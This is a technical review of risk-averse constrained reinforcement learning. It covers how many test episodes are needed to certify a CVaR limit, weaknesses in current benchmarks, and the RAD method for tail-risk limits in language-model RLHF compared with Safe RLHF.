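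Papers on safe learning tend to apply risk aversion to the cost but not to the reward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a distributional critic to estimate the CVaR of costs and a separate group of critics for the reward. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) comes closer to applying it to both, because it predicts quantiles for both the return and the cost. However, it uses only the worst quantiles for the cost and the full distribution of the return to encourage exploration.

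This kind of agent can already estimate the CVaR of its return from its predictions, but choosing the action with the best predicted CVaR in each state would optimise neither static nor nested risk.

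## How well have the methods been tested, and can a tail-risk limit be verified?

An agent can keep its own estimate of CVaR under the limit while the true CVaR is above it. To check, a designer can fix the policy, run it for new episodes and calculate the CVaR of the observed costs. This figure is also an estimate, so certifying a limit means showing with a stated confidence, say 95%, that the true CVaR does not exceed it. That usually takes thousands of episodes, and recent papers use far fewer.

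### How many test episodes a certificate takes

The CVaR of n test costs is roughly the average of the αn highest, so its accuracy depends on αn, not on n. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates a bound that Brown proved in 2007. With probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR_α(C) ≤ Ĉ + (b − a) √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) )

where Ĉ is the CVaR of the test costs and every possible cost lies between a and b. The episodes must be independent and come from one fixed policy. The bound also assumes that costs vary continuously, as Thomas (2020) notes in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. Many benchmarks count unsafe steps, which gives whole numbers, but adding a tiny random amount to each recorded cost gets round this.

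Suppose costs lie between 0 and 100, the limit on CVaR is 10, and the CVaR measured in the test is 5. Showing with 95% confidence that the true CVaR is within the limit requires an error term of at most 5, which takes about 8,200 episodes in the tail. The test then needs about 164,000 episodes in total at α = 0.05 and 819,000 at α = 0.01.

Brown's bound is pessimistic about safe policies because it uses the full range of 100, even if costs rarely come near it. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound in which the true CVaR replaces the range under the square root. The true CVaR is unknown, but a designer can substitute the limit of 10 and calculate how likely a test result of 5 would be if the true value were 10 or more. That probability falls below 5% after about 9,400 episodes at α = 0.05, or 47,000 at α = 0.01.

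*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) uses a cruder method that looks only at the worst test episode, and starts by bounding VaR. If a policy exceeded some cost in more than 5% of episodes, the chance that 59 test episodes all stayed at or below that cost would be less than 5%. The highest of 59 test costs is therefore an upper bound on VaR at α = 0.05, with 95% confidence. At α = 0.01, the same confidence requires 299 episodes.

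For CVaR, they also need to know the highest possible cost. Suppose no test episode costs more than 5. The test then shows that at most some small fraction ε of all episodes cost more, and in the worst case these all cost 100. The CVaR is therefore at most 5 + 95ε/α, and keeping this below 10 requires ε to be at most α/19. The different methods compare as follows:

| What the designer certifies | Result in the test | Episodes at α = 0.05 | Episodes at α = 0.01 |
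|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at most 10 | Highest cost is 10 | 59 | 299 |
| CVaR at most 10, from the worst episode | Highest cost is 5 | 1,137 | 5,691 |
| CVaR at most 10, from the 2020 bound | CVaR is 5 | 9,400 | 47,000 |
| CVaR at most 10, from Brown's bound | CVaR is 5 | 164,000 | 819,000 |

The worst-episode method can't certify a policy that exceeds the limit in rare episodes, even when its CVaR is within the limit. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 40 in one episode out of 100 and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 8 at α = 0.05, which is within the limit. But a test with 1,137 episodes will almost certainly include a cost of 40, and the method then gives a bound above 40. The 2020 bound can certify this policy, but it takes about 58,000 episodes if the measured CVaR is 8.

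All the CVaR figures depend on the cost ceiling of 100. Thomas and Learned-Miller proposed another upper bound on CVaR in 2019 and wrote that it did not depend on the highest possible value. Thomas corrected this in an erratum, which states that the bound does not depend on the lowest possible value. Their bound suits discrete costs, but the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to 1/α², so going from α = 0.05 to α = 0.01 takes 25 times as many episodes instead of five times as many.

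No test is long enough to certify a CVaR limit without a ceiling on the cost or some substitute for one. A one-in-a-million disaster that costs a billion adds 20,000 to the CVaR at α = 0.05, and a test with a few thousand episodes would almost certainly miss it. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) covers light-tailed and heavy-tailed costs, using assumptions about how quickly the probability of larger costs falls. The test can't confirm these assumptions because they concern outcomes rarer than any it includes.

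### Why training estimates don't count

If training with a Lagrange multiplier goes well, the estimated CVaR ends up close to the limit. That leaves little margin for error, and even an unbiased estimate is too low about half the time. A designer who wants to certify a limit of 10 should therefore train with a lower one, such as 5, and accept some loss of reward.

The algorithm itself cannot reliably determine whether a policy near the limit satisfies it. Tangri and Calliess analyse the relative error in the estimated gap between CVaR and the limit. With N episodes per batch, the squared relative error is at most of order 1/(αN) if the gap is proportional to the difference between CVaR and VaR. But as a policy approaches the limit, the gap shrinks towards zero, while the policy's CVaR can stay well above its VaR. The assumption then fails, and the sign of the estimated gap depends largely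 on chance.

Training also selects policies partly because their estimated costs are low, which biases the estimates downwards. New test episodes remove this bias, but the bias can return if the designer tests several agents and keeps one that passes. If ten agents all violate the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* builds a confidence statement into planning. If the estimated CVaR at a node of the search tree is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, once the search has visited the node

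4 ln(2K/δ) / (α²ε²)

times, where K is the number of constraints. (The paper's α is a confidence level, which is 1 − α here.) With one constraint, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, this is about 590,000 visits at α = 0.05 and 14.8 million at α = 0.01. These are visits to each node, not to the whole tree. The formula also has no term for the number of steps, although each step can cost up to 1 and the total can therefore grow with episode length. Long episodes presumably need even more visits.

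A certificate from a simulator is valid only for the simulator. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how to transfer one to the real system if the two cost distributions differ by no more than a known amount. This permitted difference in effect adds to the sampling error. In the example with a ceiling of 100, a limit of 10 and a highest test cost of 5, the simulated probabilities must be within α/19 of the real ones, even with unlimited episodes. That is about a quarter of a percentage point at α = 0.05 and a twentieth of a point at α = 0.01. Few designers could show that a simulator of traffic or surgery is that accurate.

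Akella and colleagues draw each robot's starting position and controller settings uniformly from a fixed set, so their certificates apply to that mix of conditions. A robot that mostly starts in the difficult conditions in that set could have a much higher CVaR.

### What the benchmarks measure

Many standard safety tasks were designed for limits on average cost and have little randomness of their own. In their speed tests, for example, Lee and colleagues added noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5% of the action range, and this noise produces the tail.

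Adding noise is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm converges, but it is a weak test of how the algorithm handles rare disasters. Small, frequent disturbances tend to produce a thin tail, where CVaR is not far above the mean, so a slightly stricter limit on average speed might have had much the same effect as the limit on CVaR.

Tasks with a separate rare event are more informative. In the guarded maze, the agent can't affect whether the guard is present. The CityLearn energy task in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is similar. Each episode covers a month in 720 steps, and power cuts affect about 10% of them, sometimes for hours at a time.

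Recent papers differ in almost every other respect:

| Study | Tasks | Risk levels | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Four navigation tasks, two walking robots | 0.25 | Five other constrained methods |
| ORAC | Guarded maze, two navigation tasks, CityLearn | 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5 | WCSAC and SAC with an average limit |
| Lee and colleagues | Four navigation tasks, four speed tasks | 0.3 for speed | PPO without constraints |

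Kim and colleagues trained five agents per method, and the ORAC paper used ten. The mild risk levels in the robot tasks make learning easier, but CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worse half of all episodes, a larger share than "tail" usually means.

Even results on the same task are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues set up the Goal task differently from Tetteh and Fleming, and the ORAC researchers used a third version, with 400 steps, a cost limit of 10 and a longer simulator time step to speed up training. The ORAC limit allows the same cost per step as Tetteh and Fleming's limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, but the total costs have different distributions and so different tails.

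The baselines also differ. WCSAC appears in two of the three studies in the table, but with different risk estimates on the navigation tasks, so readers can't use its scores to compare the two sets of results.

None of these studies certifies a limit in the sense above. The ORAC researchers tested each navigation agent in 100 episodes, of which 25 are in the tail at α = 0.25. If each unsafe step costs 1, an episode can cost up to 400, and the 2020 bound requires about 6,500 test episodes to certify the limit of 10, assuming a measured CVaR of 5. That is about half the 12,500 episodes (5 million steps) for which each agent trained. But nearly all the agents had a measured CVaR well above 5, and those above 10 would fail any such test.

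Some agents can also break the limit even when the average over training runs meets it. In CityLearn, the average CVaR over ten runs was about 20 below the limit for both WCSAC and ORAC, but the standard deviation between runs was 39 for WCSAC and 26 for ORAC. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 30% of WCSAC agents and 25% of ORAC agents would exceed the limit, which matters because a building manager would install only one agent.

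Much of the software comes from individual papers. Lee and colleagues, for example, published the code for their method, which they say needs more computation than methods that ignore risk. Shared implementations and test settings would help more than another algorithm, because a difference between two papers' results may now come from the code, the episode length or the method.

### Tail limits for language models

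Researchers have also begun to apply tail limits to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) adds a second model that scores how harmful each response is. It maximises the average reward while limiting the average harm score, so a few very harmful responses can pass if the rest are harmless enough.

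*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Each episode is a single response with one cost at the end, and the model's input contains all the text so far. The agent therefore doesn't need a running total of costs, which removes one of the main difficulties of static risk.

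The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if every quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile, is no higher. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles, so the policy with stochastically smaller costs is at least as safe under every spectral measure, and the designer doesn't have to choose one.

Full dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD uses a weaker condition. Let Q_ref(u) and Q(u) be the cost quantiles of a reference model and the trained model, with u running from low costs to high ones. The constraint is

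∫₀¹ w(u) (Q_ref(u) − Q(u))₊ du ≥ κ

where w is a weighting function and κ is the required improvement. The integral counts the quantiles where the trained model is better and ignores those where it is worse.

A model can therefore satisfy the constraint while its tail gets worse. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −40 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. With CVaR weights at α = 0.1, the integral is 10 × 0.05 × 40 = 20, which meets a requirement of at least 10 even though the CVaR has risen from 0 to 30.

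Chittepu and colleagues prove an identity that explains this. The fall in spectral risk equals the weighted improvement minus the weighted deterioration, which in the example is 20 − 50 = −30. The constraint guarantees a fall of at least κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. They report that the deterioration typically approaches zero towards the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

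In each update, the algorithm samples responses, estimates the cost quantiles and uses a smoothed version of the integral to compute a policy gradient. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. RAD still maximizes the average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, so it is risk-averse only about costs.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The reference was the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions. They trained three models for each of seven weightings, with κ = 10, and gave Safe RLHF an average limit that required the same improvement. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model rated safe, and a comparison on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. On HarmBench, another language model, GPT-4o-mini,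 judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Model | Rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR at α = 0.1 | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR at α = 0.1 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights (3u²) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
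| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With the two other weightings, 94% and 96% of responses were rated safe. The paper describes RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF as consistent, but the versions with equal weights and VaR did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on this measure. The CVaR version did best, but its lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between its three training runs (standard deviations of 7 to 8 percentage points). The evidence is stronger for power weights, where the standard deviations are 2 to 3 points and the lead is almost 10.

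The CVaR version had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, a trade-off one would expect from a tail limit. The reward model rated its responses less helpful than Safe RLHF's more than half the time, and the same was true of the VaR version and one other. The remaining four versions scored about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and all seven scored as more helpful than the reference model.

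These tests measure typical responses better than the worst ones. The HarmBench comparisons count how often one response is less harmful than another, but not by how much. The CVaR results do measure the tail, but they rely on scores from the same cost model that RAD trained against. A learned model is also likely to be least reliable for extreme responses, since its training data contains few of them.

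An earlier method from 2025, also by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a screening stage to Safe RLHF that calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost from held-out data. RAD has no such stage for the tail, although the CVaR bounds described above would provide one if the cost scores had a known upper limit.

### Simulation and real use

Finance has long used risk limits. Prashanth and Fu mention portfolios that maximise average return under a limit on variance, and limits on value at risk (VaR), a term from the financial industry. But a bank that applies a VaR limit to its traders is not using risk-averse reinforcement learning.

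The studies covered here tested learning agents only in simulation, on historical data or on benchmark prompts. Zhang and Godin's hedging agents traded in simulated markets, and Moghimi and Ku tested their portfolio agents on past prices. CityLearn is a simulator, and Zeng and Dixit's four-legged robot also met unfamiliar conditions in simulation. Akella and colleagues also used simulation to verify a system of three cooperating robots that had to reach their goals without colliding.

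None of these studies reports putting an agent into regular use, but the published record probably understates use in finance, because a trading firm has little reason to publish a policy that makes money. The record is a better guide to use in robotics, where researchers usually want to show a working machine.

### How mature is the field?

Researchers differ on how well developed the field is. Lee and colleagues refer to "a deep literature on risk-averse methods" with many applications in robust control. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, also from 2025, says that only "a few papers have begun to study" risk-constrained decision processes, and that the algorithms in those papers lack guarantees for a finite amount of data.

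The two descriptions are compatible because the first is about risk-averse methods in general and the second is about constraints. "Embryonic" is the wrong word for work on risk-averse objectives. Howard and Matheson's work dates from 1972, exact methods for static CVaR have existed since at least 2011, and the main terms of the best regret bounds now match the known lower bound. Prashanth and Fu's survey is 157 pages long and covers only policy gradient methods.

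The same survey shows how much less work there was on tail constraints in 2022. Its chapter on risk as a constraint has about 16 pages on variance, three on chance constraints and two on CVaR. Several new algorithms have appeared since then, including SRCPO, ORAC and RAD, so this part of the field is young but active. The second description is also somewhat too harsh, because Kim and colleagues had already proved that SRCPO finds the global optimum in small problems, although they did not bound how much data it needs.

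Work that combines risk-averse objectives with risk-averse constraints can fairly be called "embryonic", because there are only a few methods and their experiments barely test the combination. The testing of tail limits in general is also embryonic, even though the statistical tools for certifying a CVaR limit have existed since 2007 and running a few thousand extra episodes in a simulator is practical. Researchers could start reporting confidence bounds on CVaR now, without any new theory.
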